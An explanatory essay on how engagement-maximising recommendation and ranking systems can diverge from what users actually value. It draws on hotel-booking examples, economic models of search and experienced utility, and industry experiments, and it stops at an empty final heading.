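# When platforms maximise engagement and users want good choices

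## What the platform maximises and what the user wants

A recommendation system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. The items may be posts, videos, products, hotels or other people's accounts. According to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon launched the first widely known recommendation system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed soon after, but social media companies made little use of the technique until the 2010s. Search results can also count as a recommendation system. The hotel booking site Booking.com says in *How we work* (2025) that its search results are the recommendation system its customers use most.

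Designers usually build these systems to increase something the platform can count, such as clicks, bookings or minutes watched, while users want the option that is worth most to them. Often the same item does well by both standards. Misalignment occurs when the item that scores best for the platform is not the one worth most to the user.

### Collect, predict, sort

The system works in three steps. First, it collects candidates. A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely, so a quick, rough filter cuts them to a few hundred. On a hotel site, the traveller does much of this filtering by typing in a city and dates.

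Next, the system estimates the chance that the user will click on, like, comment on, book or keep watching each candidate. It uses a statistical model trained on records of past behaviour, and the predictions are essentially based on what similar people did with similar items. The records are enormous. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, generates data on more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are weak for any one person and any one post. By Narayanan's 2023 figures, users engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, at finding posts that will appeal to a large crowd or a particular niche.

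Last comes sorting. The system turns its predictions into one score per item and lists the items from the highest score down. In the traditional design, which Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe for lay readers, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

Here P(like) is the predicted chance that the user will like the item, and engineers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Such a change can reverse the order of two posts even when the user's tastes stay the same. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking the first post and a 0.1% chance of resharing it, while for the second post the chances are 4% and 1%. If a like counts 1 and a reshare counts 30, the first post scores 0.13 and the second 0.34. If a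 reshare counts 1.5, the scores are about 0.10 and 0.055, so the first post ranks higher.

On some platforms, a neural network produces the score directly. Staff still decide how much each kind of past behaviour is worth, but they do so before training, and the network learns from labels based on those values.

X, formerly Twitter, is a current example that outsiders can inspect. The company released the ranking code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The feed draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a worldwide pool of other posts. A model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of those probabilities. Most large platforms also remove items that break their rules before collecting candidates, and reshuffle the list slightly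 after sorting, for instance to break up a run of posts from one source.

### The number and what it stands for

The ranking objective is the quantity that a recommendation system is designed to maximise. Most ranking objectives consist largely of engagement, meaning any user action that a platform records and tries to increase, such as a click, a booking, a like or time spent. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click. Uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails, and YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time. When several sellers offer the same flight at the same price, the flight comparison site momondo still orders them mainly by click-through rate and by what each seller pays per click.

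How a company earns its money strongly influences which action it counts. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) describe this pattern in *Economic Recommender Systems*, a review of 135 papers. A shop that earns from each sale has reason to steer customers towards its more profitable goods. A site funded by advertising may prefer more clicks, since clicks bring people to the adverts. A subscription service such as Netflix may aim for overall engagement, which correlates with retention (whether users keep returning over weeks or months).

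Platforms maximise engagement partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they can measure clicks immediately for every item. Companies also have broader aims, such as keeping users happy and getting them to come back, but an algorithm can't use these to pick one post for one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace that small decision to its effects months later. Moehring and colleagues add that firms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers.

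Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of one they cannot observe directly. In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. Lawyers had shown the jury internal milestones in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg answered that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*.

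A proxy that is a good guide at first can become a bad one later. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) illustrates this with a toy model of a content feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of interactions, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, which add up to total utility. The four compete for limited attention and screen space, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. An even split gives each of them 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and interaction quality, the two measures in the designer's proxy, it ends with about 7.1 on each and nothing on the others, a total of roughly 14. In the model's simulation, total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls, while the proxy keeps improving. The fall depends on the assumption that the four compete for a fixed budget. Without that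 competition, raising one need not lower the others.

The relevant quantity for the user is true valuation, which is what an option is worth to them on informed reflection, net of price, time and effort. Economists measure this worth against the outside option, which is what the user would do if they chose nothing the platform shows. A traveller, for example, might phone a hotel directly or stay at home. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) builds its whole model of recommendation on this comparison. At each visit the user looks at a short list and takes either the best item on it or the outside option. Engagement goes up by one whenever the user takes something from the list, and utility goes up by the chosen option's worth.

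When the choice is a purchase, the natural measure of the user's gain is consumer surplus, the value a buyer gets minus the price paid, summed over buyers. A traveller who would have paid £190 for a room that costs £120 adds £70 to it. Donnelly and colleagues estimated consumer surplus on a real platform in a large field experiment, which *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises. Personalised rankings brought users substantial but uneven gains compared with a single bestseller list for everybody. Recommendations can therefore benefit users, and the dispute is over how much of the possible benefit is lost when platforms rank by an engagement score.

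Platforms rarely run such studies for every ranking decision. They generally rely instead on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes this assumption as useful but imperfect, because the clicks and views that platforms collect in bulk reflect fast, emotional reactions more than considered ones.

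### Four hotels

An invented example shows how much the possible objectives can differ. A booking site shows each of four hotels to 100 visitors, always in the same place on the page. Some visitors click to see the hotel's details, and some of those book. The site earns a commission on each booking. Net value is what the stay is worth, on average, to the people who book it, minus the price, time and effort. Visitors who do not book gain nothing.

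| Hotel | Clicks | Bookings | Commission per booking | Net value per booking | Total commission | Total net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | £15 | £10 | £45 | £30 |
| B | 15 | 6 | £12 | £25 | £72 | £150 |
| C | 5 | 4 | £15 | £70 | £60 | £280 |
| D | 10 | 2 | £50 | £20 | £100 | £40 |

Ranking by clicks puts hotel A first, ranking by bookings puts B first, and ranking by commission puts D first. Travellers do best with C, which yields £280 of net value for every 100 people who see it, compared with £30 for A. The click ranking is close to the worst available for travellers, since it puts the hotel with the least total value first and the one with the most last.

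The click column doesn't show how many people book. Of the 30 people who open A's page, 27 leave without booking, as might happen if the hotel has an attractive photograph but a disappointing room. Only five people open C's page, perhaps because its photograph is dull, but four of them book.

Combining the objectives does not help C either. Suppose the site ranks the hotels separately by clicks, bookings and commission, then adds up each hotel's three ranks, so that a lower total is better. B comes first with 5, A and D tie on 8, and C comes last with 9. B is a respectable choice for travellers, worth £150 to them, but C is the best hotel and ranks last because none of the three measures reflects what makes it good. The site has every figure in the table except those about net value.

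The figures were chosen so that each objective picks a different hotel, so they cannot show how often that happens. The inputs are realistic, though. Booking.com's default order depends on each property's click-through rate, gross bookings and bookings net of cancellations, and *How we work* lists the commission a property pays among the other things that can influence its place. The company gives clicks and bookings a large role because, it says, they "directly reflect" a property's appeal and how satisfied its guests tend to be. That would be wrong for hotels A and C, but Booking.com also uses other signals, such as review scores, which might correct the mistake.

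Many travellers choose from lists of this kind. Online travel agencies took 27% of all online hotel bookings in 2020, and 38% in Europe, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Ranking boosts*. *Ranking boosts* also examines how sellers rise in the rankings by paying more commission.

### The case for engagement

People who run platforms reply that serving users well also serves the company. Asked about Instagram's goals at the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg cited a "basic assumption" that people will use a thing more if it is valuable to them. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) also reports testimony from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that decisions that are profitable but bad for people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run. De Biasio and colleagues find a similar assumption underlying the academic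 literature on recommendation, that a system which creates value for users will benefit the firm through engagement, loyalty and retention.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. People engage with what is worth most to them.
2. The platform earns most when users gain most.
3. Engagement records how strongly people care.
4. Choices in the moment match what people want on reflection.

If all four premises hold, a platform that maximises engagement will also serve its users and have a financial reason to keep doing so. The argument has some merit. Somebody who returns every week to the same cookery channel probably does like it, and a booking site that kept sending its customers to bad hotels would probably lose some of them. But each premise can be false even when the other three are true.

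People may engage with the wrong thing because they lack information. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user may click on an item just to find out more about it, or reply to a post out of anger. Most people who clicked on hotel A learned more and left.

The site's earnings can fail to track users' gains even when everyone is well informed. Hotel D brings the site more money than any other hotel because its commission is high, and travellers get £40 of value from it.

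A count of bookings can also miss how strongly guests feel, because it gives every booking the same weight, whatever the stay was worth. B gets more bookings than C, six to four, even though the average guest at C gains nearly three times as much. This happens without anyone making an error or being overcharged.

The premise about reflection concerns a weakness other than ignorance. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest knows what chips are like but may still hope that the host will move the bowl. A well-meaning host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more will refill it.

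Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume a platform whose only aim is its users' welfare, and show that it can still choose badly because it sees what people do and has to guess what they want. Greed, which critics of engagement ranking often treat as the whole problem, is a good explanation for hotel D. But a charity could run the same booking site, refuse all commission and rank by clicks, sincerely believing that clicks show what travellers like, and hotel A would still come first.

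## What counts as a user's true valuation

Anyone who thinks the charity has ranked its hotels badly needs some idea of what each stay was worth to the traveller. This is hard to determine because a traveller may have one opinion of a hotel while looking at its photographs, another while kept awake by the bar downstairs, and another a month later. Any of these opinions might change if the traveller found out what the hotel next door was like.

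A user's true valuation could be any of four things. Expected value is what the user expects an item to be worth before they try it. Experienced value is how good or bad the item is while the user is consuming it. Reflective value is how the user judges the item when they think it over afterwards. Full-information value is the value the user would assign if they knew how good every available option would turn out to be for them.

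### Choosing by expectation

Films, songs and hotels are what economists call experience goods, because people can't be sure how much they will like them until they have tried them. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, describe the user's problem with a short model. Each film n is worth some amount xₙ to the user, in money terms. Beforehand the user has only beliefs p about those amounts, and picks the film with the highest expected utility:

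choice = the film n that maximises E_p[u(xₙ)]

Here u converts money into utility. Two people who would end up valuing a film equally may choose differently because they start with different beliefs. A recommendation helps by shifting those beliefs, and in the model it has value only if it changes the choice. Someone who was already going to watch a particular film gains nothing from an accurate prediction that they will love it, except perhaps saving a few minutes of searching.

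The formula also shows why expected value is a poor standard for judging recommendations. Users in the model always choose whatever has the highest expected value, so by that standard every choice is correct, even when it disappoints. Yet disappointment is common, and the 2023 post *Ranking by engagement* observes that the most appealing content is often the most disappointing.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

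The economists' version of this distinction comes from Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Later economists used it to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices. Kahneman and colleagues call the older notion experienced utility and the newer one decision utility.

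Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility. An observer who saw only the patient's choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

Economists ignored experienced utility because they thought that nobody could measure it and that rational people would choose what gives them the best experience anyway. Kahneman and colleagues dispute both claims. People can report how they feel from moment to moment, as colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital did every 60 seconds. The total utility of an episode is then the sum of its moments, possibly after rescaling the reports, with every minute counting equally whenever it occurs. This follows from three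 assumptions: adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged, improving any moment never lowers it, and replacing one part with a better part improves the whole.

People don't remember experiences by adding up minutes in this way. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, though it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Most could say correctly which had lasted longer. They seem to have judged each trial by its worst moment and its end, which was less unpleasant in the longer trial.

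The episodes were brief and mostly unpleasant, and Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative. Still, they show that a person's later verdict can be wrong by their own standards. When people directly compared descriptions of a long and a short trial, almost everyone picked the short one. People who rated such descriptions one at a time mostly favoured the longer one. A guest usually rates a hotel without comparing it with anything, so a star rating looks more like the one-at-a-time judgement.

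### Three hard cases

Suppose a viewer starts a long thriller at eleven at night, enjoys all of it and regrets it in the morning. A student signs up for a demanding statistics course, dislikes most of it, and years later is very glad to have taken it. A guest pays £120 for a hotel room worth £160 to them and loves it. They don't know that a room across the street, at the same price, would have been worth £190 to them.

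| Standard | Film | Course | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Good choice | Good choice | Good choice |
| Experienced value | Good choice | Bad choice | Good choice |
| Reflective value | Bad choice | Good choice | Good choice |
| Full-information value | Depends on the reason for regret | Good choice | Second best |

Whether the film was a good choice depends on how much of what followed is counted. Kahneman and colleagues allow an outcome to include several separate episodes, such as a safari and the later evenings spent showing slides of it. The film's total could therefore include the next day's tiredness, and if the day was bad enough, experienced value would count against the film too. A viewer who hadn't noticed that the film ran for three hours might have chosen differently with that information. If they already knew, the conflict is between what the same person wants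 at night and in the morning, which some economists model as a divided self.

The course is harder to value by adding up moments. The student's later enjoyment of statistics should presumably count, but it is unclear how much of a good afternoon at work ten years later should be credited to the course. *Back to Kahneman*, a critique of the approach, argues that an episode can be measured this way only if it is fully independent of the episodes it might be combined with, and that such episodes may be hard to find. A course can hardly be independent of later episodes, since its purpose is to change them. The student may also value it for reasons that have little to do with pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where somebody has already judged that experience is what matters, a judgement that is reasonable for an evening's entertainment but doubtful for an education.

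If the course ended with an unexpectedly good mark, the student could be misremembering it, as people did with the cold water. One test is whether the student would still be glad to have taken the course after seeing an accurate record of all the miserable weeks. If so, the later judgement deserves more weight than the complaints made at the time.

In the hotel example, only the full-information standard reveals the problem. The guest gains £40 and will leave a glowing review, but they would have gained £30 more at the hotel across the street and will probably never find out. Leaving out this loss is a serious omission when judging a recommendation system, because ranking means comparing options and users try very few of them.

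*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) uses full information as a benchmark in a model of repeated choice. Some simulated users choose unaided, some get recommendations, and "oracle" users know what every item is worth to them. When liking one item suggests that a user will like similar ones, the unaided users stay closest to whatever they consumed last. Users who get recommendations range more widely, but not as widely as the oracle users. Users can therefore be reasonably content with a narrow range of items while missing better ones.

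Full information about a film has to mean knowing how good you would find it, not knowing everything about it. A viewer who knew everything about a murder mystery would know the murderer, and the film would be worth much less to them.

The most defensible standard for a user's true valuation is therefore the judgement they would reach if they knew how each option would go for them and what it would cost, and compared the options side by side. They would count the lost £30 and the miserable weeks, and would not mistake a good ending for a good experience. The drawback is that nobody can observe this judgement directly. Clicks, ratings and reports of pleasure are all evidence of it, of varying quality.

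### When recommendations change tastes

How much a user would like something can change, although the discussion so far assumes it is fixed. People often learn to like things, and they tire of them too. A recommendation system affects both, because it influences what they hear and watch.

"Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste", by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026), models how taste changes with exposure. Its central assumption is that enjoyment of a style rises with the first exposures, peaks, and then falls as the style becomes stale. A curator, which may be an algorithm or a person, picks what to show to maximise engagement. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, a summary of the article, Knight notes that tastes take years to develop, while platforms' tests generally run for weeks or months.

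The curator can go wrong in two ways. It may account for familiarity but plan over too short a period to benefit from building up a new taste. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and leave out the effect of its own past recommendations. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that in the second case the rate at which the curator tries new things eventually falls to zero.

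A platform's predictions can be accurate while a user's satisfaction falls. Suppose a listener gets 6 units of enjoyment from a familiar style and 2 from an unfamiliar one, which would rise to 9 after ten hearings. The platform tries the unfamiliar style twice, records a low score and drops it. It then plays the familiar style until enjoyment slips to 5 and then to 4. Its predictions can still be exactly right, because the familiar style now scores 4 and the unfamiliar one would still score about 2 if the platform tried it again. The data keep confirming the ranking, so the platform never plays the unfamiliar style often enough for the listener's enjoyment to reach 9. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

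The main result is that a less accurate system can leave listeners better off in the long run. With moderate prediction errors, listeners hear overplayed material less often and may come to like unfamiliar material. Knight proves that welfare rises and then falls as errors increase, because very large errors produce bad recommendations. Dolan adds that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials.

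The model is a problem for any standard that values one song at a time. On a first hearing, the listener may expect little of the unfamiliar style, enjoy it little and sincerely judge it to be poor, but its value lies in what later hearings would be like. Knight deals with this by measuring enjoyment over a long period, counting later enjoyment somewhat less, and so evaluates a whole sequence of recommendations. That seems right, but listeners are badly placed to judge such sequences for themselves. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repetition. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) attributes part of the wider problem to people's tendency to underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances.

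We don't know how much of this happens on real platforms. Knight used no data on subscribers. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that a platform could add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. Knight's favourite example, that an algorithm in 1978 would have buried hip-hop, is also weaker than it looks because, by Knight's own account, human gatekeepers resisted the genre for years, and even black radio stations remained wary of it after its first commercial hit.

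A large experiment on Netflix gives some reason to doubt that better prediction must narrow what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) covers 8.5 million users and finds that improved recommendations shifted viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. Overall engagement also rose. But the result describes viewing across the whole service, so each viewer could still be seeing more of the same. Higher engagement also doesn't rule out boredom several years later. To test Knight's prediction properly, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare algorithmic recommendations with human selections.

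### Does true valuation invite paternalism?

Many economists would object to a platform claiming that its users really value something other than what they choose. Users know their own tastes, budgets and plans, while the platform has only a record of their clicks and purchases. A company that claimed to know its users' true valuations could also use the claim to justify showing them whatever it liked, and could dismiss any contrary behaviour as a mistake.

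The usual reply is that the user's own judgement can reveal the gap, so no expert has to overrule the user. The regret about the film, for example, was the viewer's own. Similarly, a guest who paid £120 for a room but would pay no more than £80 to repeat the stay has valued the disappointment at £40.

Asking what people would pay is a good test for ordinary disappointments, provided they are asked at the right time. Kahneman and colleagues class willingness to pay as a measure of decision utility, so it is open to the same errors as choice. The amnesiac would pay as much for the toaster that gives shocks as for the other one. What people would pay before trying an item therefore does little to show that they chose wrongly. What they would pay afterwards, or once they have the relevant facts, is much better evidence, though the cold-water experiment suggests that later judgements also need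 checking.

The reply is weaker for the happy hotel guest, because there is no later complaint to cite. The site might infer from similar travellers that the guest would have preferred the hotel across the street. This prediction about the guest's judgement could be wrong, but the site could test it by showing comparable guests the full details of both hotels and seeing which they prefer.

Changing tastes are the hardest case for the reply. If a platform plays a style until the listener likes it, the listener's later approval doesn't show that the platform encouraged the right taste, because the platform's decision helped produce that approval. The listener might have come to like some other style just as much, and would then have approved of that instead.

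Even a clear gap between choice and value doesn't show that anyone should interfere. Kahneman and colleagues aim to reject one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them. They say they are not trying to support paternalism, and they think the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse coercive power are sounder reasons for leaving people alone.

Those reasons are weaker objections to reordering a list than to removing items from it, because users can scroll past a recommendation they don't want. A booking site also has to put some hotel first. Ranking by clicks is itself a choice about what to show people, and it is no more respectful of travellers than ranking by what they would say about each hotel after their stay.

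## What a click says about value

The first premise in the case for engagement is that people engage with what is worth most to them. This is doubtful for clicks, because a traveller clicks on a hotel to see its details and has so far seen only what the results page showed, such as a photograph, a price and a star rating. The click is therefore evidence of the value the traveller expects. The premise could still be roughly right if the hotels that look good on the results page are usually the ones travellers prefer once they know more.

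### How users search and what they buy

Compiani, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Online Search and Product Rankings*, give every item two scores. The search index measures how attractive and visible an item is before the user opens it. The utility index measures how good the item is to the user once they know its details. Moving an item up the list raises its search index but does not change its utility index.

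Users open items in order of search index, from highest to lowest. They stop when the best item found so far is worth at least as much as the next item's search index, and buy that best item. If nothing they opened is worth more than the outside option, which is worth zero, they buy nothing.

In the paper's example, three items have search indices of 100, 90 and 60 and utility indices of 70, 20 and 40. The user opens item 1 and finds that it is worth 70. Item 2 has a search index of 90, so it might be better, but the user opens it too and finds that it is worth only 20. Item 3's search index is 60, which is less than 70, so the user stops and buys item 1.

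A quicker way to predict the purchase is to take the lower of each item's two indices. The user will buy the item for which this minimum is highest, which we can call B. They won't buy any other item, A, because one of A's indices must be lower than both of B's. If it is A's search index, the user opens B first and stops there, because B's utility index is higher than A's search index. If it is A's utility index, the user may open A first, but they will still go on to open B, because B's search index is higher than A's utility index, and they will prefer B.

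Now add a fourth item, with a search index of 50 and a utility index of 95.

| Item | Search index | Utility index | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 4, in a poor position | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| 4, in a better position | 80 | 95 | 80 |

When item 4 is in the poor position, the user still stops after two clicks and never learns that the best item was further down. If a better position raises its search index to 80, the user opens items 1 and 2, then opens item 4 because 80 is more than the 70 they have already found. They buy item 4 and get 95 instead of 70. Any search index above 70 would have been enough, but 65 would have changed nothing. Some other item has to move down to make room, but demoting item 2 would do no harm. If item 2's search index fell below 80, the user would also avoid a wasted click.

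With item 4 in the poor position, items 1 and 2 get one click each and the other two get none. A platform that ranked by clicks would place item 2, the worst of the four, above item 4, which is worth almost five times as much. More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because nobody opens item 4.

### Why people open things they expect little from

A click may not even show which item the user expects to be best. The search procedure comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed in 1979 that it is the best way to search when opening an item costs time and effort. In that theory an item's search index is the number s that solves

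c = E[max(u − s, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the item and u is its uncertain worth. In words, s is how good the user's best find would have to be before opening this item stopped being worth the trouble.

Suppose hotel X is certain to be worth 60, while hotel Y is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, so Y is worth 50 on average. If opening a page takes effort worth 5, the formula gives X a search index of 55 and Y a search index of 90. The user should open Y first, and does, despite expecting less of it, because they can leave if it disappoints. Users therefore tend to click on items that might be excellent over items that are reliably decent. A better position raises an item's index by making the item easier to reach. If opening Y took effort worth only 1, its search index would be 98.

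A page can get more clicks because it is less informative. UNSW BusinessThink's *Finding the sweet spot for online product recommendation sales* describes research in which some shoppers saw only product names. These shoppers clicked on more products and stayed longer than those who also saw prices or reviews, but they often gave up in frustration.

The purchase rule doesn't require users to solve equations, which few people do when looking for a hotel. Compiani and colleagues show that the same two numbers can describe users who take the first item that is good enough, and users who work down a list from the top and may give up at any point.

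### Clicks and bookings on Expedia

To see how far the two indices differ in practice, Compiani and colleagues used records from the travel site Expedia for late 2012 to mid-2013. For 120,883 of the searches, Expedia had placed the hotels in random order, so a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality. Users saw about 24 hotels and opened 1.1 on average, and 13% of the searches ended in a booking. Every search in the data includes at least one click.

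Among the 50 hotels that Expedia displayed most often, those with more clicks also tended to have more bookings, but the relationship was loose. Compiani and colleagues use the term "click bait" for hotels that users often clicked on but rarely booked. Other hotels, which they call "diamonds in the rough", got few clicks, but a relatively high share of those clicks led to bookings. Some of this variation must be chance, since there was only about one booking for every eight clicks. Some travellers may also have found a hotel on Expedia and booked it elsewhere.

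The fitted model is stronger evidence because it draws on far more hotels. It estimates how much each feature of a hotel adds to the hotel's search index, which governs clicks, and to its utility index, which governs which of the opened hotels a user books.

| Feature | Effect on search index | Effect on utility index |
|---|---|---|
| One more star | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| On promotion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| One more point for location | 0.10 | 0.01 |
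| One more point in reviews | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Part of a chain | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| $100 more on the price | −0.29 | −0.27 |

Stars, promotions and location all attract clicks, but their estimated effects on booking are too small to distinguish from zero. Being part of a chain matters about three times as much for booking as for clicking, while price matters almost equally for both. Travellers may still care about stars, since people who click on a two-star hotel have perhaps already decided that two stars are enough. Even so, a platform that inferred tastes from clicks alone would give far too much weight to promotions and too little to chain membership.

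Clicks also depend heavily on position. In the randomly ordered searches, the hotel in first place got nearly four times as many clicks as the hotel in tenth, though it was no better on average. *The Power of Rankings* explains that this effect is harder to isolate on an ordinary results page, because platforms put their most relevant items at the top, where people also pay more attention. A platform has to correct for position before it can use clicks to infer even what users expected.

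Compiani and colleagues let the utility index stand for either what an item is finally worth to the user or what the user expects it to be worth after reading the details page. Expedia's records stop at the booking, so they can show only the expectation, not whether the stay met it.

### Promote what is better than it looks

If a platform could raise every search index above the matching utility index, users would always buy what is best for them, because the lower of the two would then be the utility index. There are too few good positions to do this, so the platform has to decide where they help most.

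Compiani and colleagues answer this with a quantity they call potential, which is an item's utility index minus its search index, averaged over users and taking its current position into account. For an item that is better than it looks, a slightly better position changes total consumer surplus by

qⱼ × f′ × (φⱼ − Σ qₖφₖ)

Here qⱼ is the share of users who choose item j, f′ is how strongly position affects its search index, and φⱼ is its potential. The sum runs over all items with positive potential. The formula subtracts it because a promoted item takes customers from the others. If an item already looks at least as good as it is, the gain is zero. The platform should therefore promote items that users underrate and move clickbait down the list.

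The obvious alternative is to sort by utility, with the best item first, but this often gives the top place to an item that users would have found anyway. Suppose a famous hotel has a search index of 100, a small hotel has a search index of 50, and the top place adds 30 to a hotel's index. A business traveller gets 95 from the famous hotel and 60 from the small one, while a family gets 60 from the famous hotel and 90 from the small one. The famous hotel has the higher average, 77.5 against 75, so a sort by utility puts it first. Both parties open it and stop there, so the family gets 60 instead of the 90 it would have got from the small hotel.

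Putting the small hotel first raises its search index to 80. Both parties still open the famous hotel first. The business traveller is happy with 95 and books the famous hotel. The family finds it is worth only 60 to them, then tries the small hotel and gets 90. The family gains 30 and the business traveller loses nothing.

Sorting by utility can also waste the top place on an item that users will ignore wherever it is. If the earlier list had a fifth item with a search index of 20 and a utility index of 100, sorting by utility would put it first. The 30 points from the top place would raise its search index only to 50, so the user would still buy item 1 and get 70. Putting item 4 first would get them 95. Item 5 also has the largest gap between its two indices, so sorting by that gap would put it first too. Compiani and colleagues instead have a computer try every arrangement of the top few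 places and then fill the rest one at a time. They also warn that users may lose trust in a ranking that keeps putting unappealing items at the top.

The published version, *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* (2024), finds that this method serves travellers better than Expedia's own order or a sort by utility, which ignores what people know before they search. The result comes from simulations with the fitted model, and no travellers saw the new ranking.

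### A hotel ranking built for clicks

De los Santos and Koulayev (2017), in *Optimizing Click-Through in Online Rankings with Endogenous Search Refinement*, designed a hotel ranking to get as many clicks as possible. They fitted a model of how people search and click to records of what visitors did on a large hotel comparison site. The model accounts for visitors re-sorting or filtering the list, which changes the hotels they see. It also estimates how much an anonymous visitor cares about price from details such as the length of the stay, the number of guests and the day of the week. The new ranking's predicted click-through rate was almost double that of the site's default order.

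Much of that increase could be good for travellers. Someone on a tight budget who used to see expensive hotels first, and perhaps left without opening any, would now see some they could afford. Price had nearly the same effect on clicks as on bookings at Expedia, so a ranking can probably learn travellers' real price sensitivity from clicks. But a ranking can also gain clicks by favouring hotels with more stars or a promotion, and on the Expedia estimates those clicks are a poor predictor of which hotel people will book.

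Their earlier working paper, *Optimizing Click-through in Online Rankings for Partially Anonymous Consumers* (2012), estimates an average gain in consumers' welfare of 173% over the original ranking. The calculation infers preferences from clicks, so if people click on promoted hotels and then reject them, it will count the promotion as something they like. The figure is informative only to the extent that clicks reveal preferences, which is in doubt.

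A better ranking also doesn't necessarily produce more clicks. In the four-item example, the user clicks twice and ends up with 70. If the results page described the items so accurately that each item's search index equalled its utility index, the user would open item 4, buy it and leave, getting 95 from a single click.

### When companies train on clicks

*Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) reports a live experiment at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer, that compared clicks with purchases as targets for the same recommender. The researchers trained three versions of the model that ranks the panel of similar items on each product page. One predicted clicks, one predicted additions to the shopping basket and one predicted orders. Each version learned from three million examples. A fourth group of shoppers saw items sorted by how often people viewed them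 in the same visit. The test ran for twelve days in spring 2025, and shoppers in each group saw the panel about 1.8 million times.

The version trained on orders lost a small but statistically significant share of clicks but sold considerably more. Its increase in sales value was more than five times that of the version trained on clicks. Apart from similarity, the click model relied mostly on star ratings and how much traffic a product got, while the order model relied more on past sales and whether the shopper had seen the product before.

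The click model in this comparison failed to raise clicks. Weiss and colleagues think the simple sort by shared visits already captured most of what makes people click. The test shows that a shop can give up some clicks and sell more, but it doesn't show what happens to sales when clicks rise sharply. The shop measures success by sales value, which gives more weight to expensive goods whether or not buyers gain more from them.

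Airbnb's engineers had noticed that guests who spent a long time on a listing's page were more likely to book it. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes a model they trained to predict long views as well as bookings, hoping that the plentiful viewing data would improve the booking predictions. Although the site still ranked listings only by predicted bookings, long views rose by a large margin and bookings stayed flat. Among the listings with many long views and few bookings, the engineers found expensive homes, homes with long descriptions that were hard to follow, and places so unusual or funny that people enjoyed looking at them. A long view is evidently not much better than a click as a sign that someone wants to stay there.

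In a passage that Data Science Central quotes, Booking.com staff describe a model that learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare them, and ended up with so many near-identical options that fewer customers booked. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), an account of the company's experience, lists this kind of over-optimisation among the reasons a more accurate model may bring no business benefit.

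### What clicks are good for

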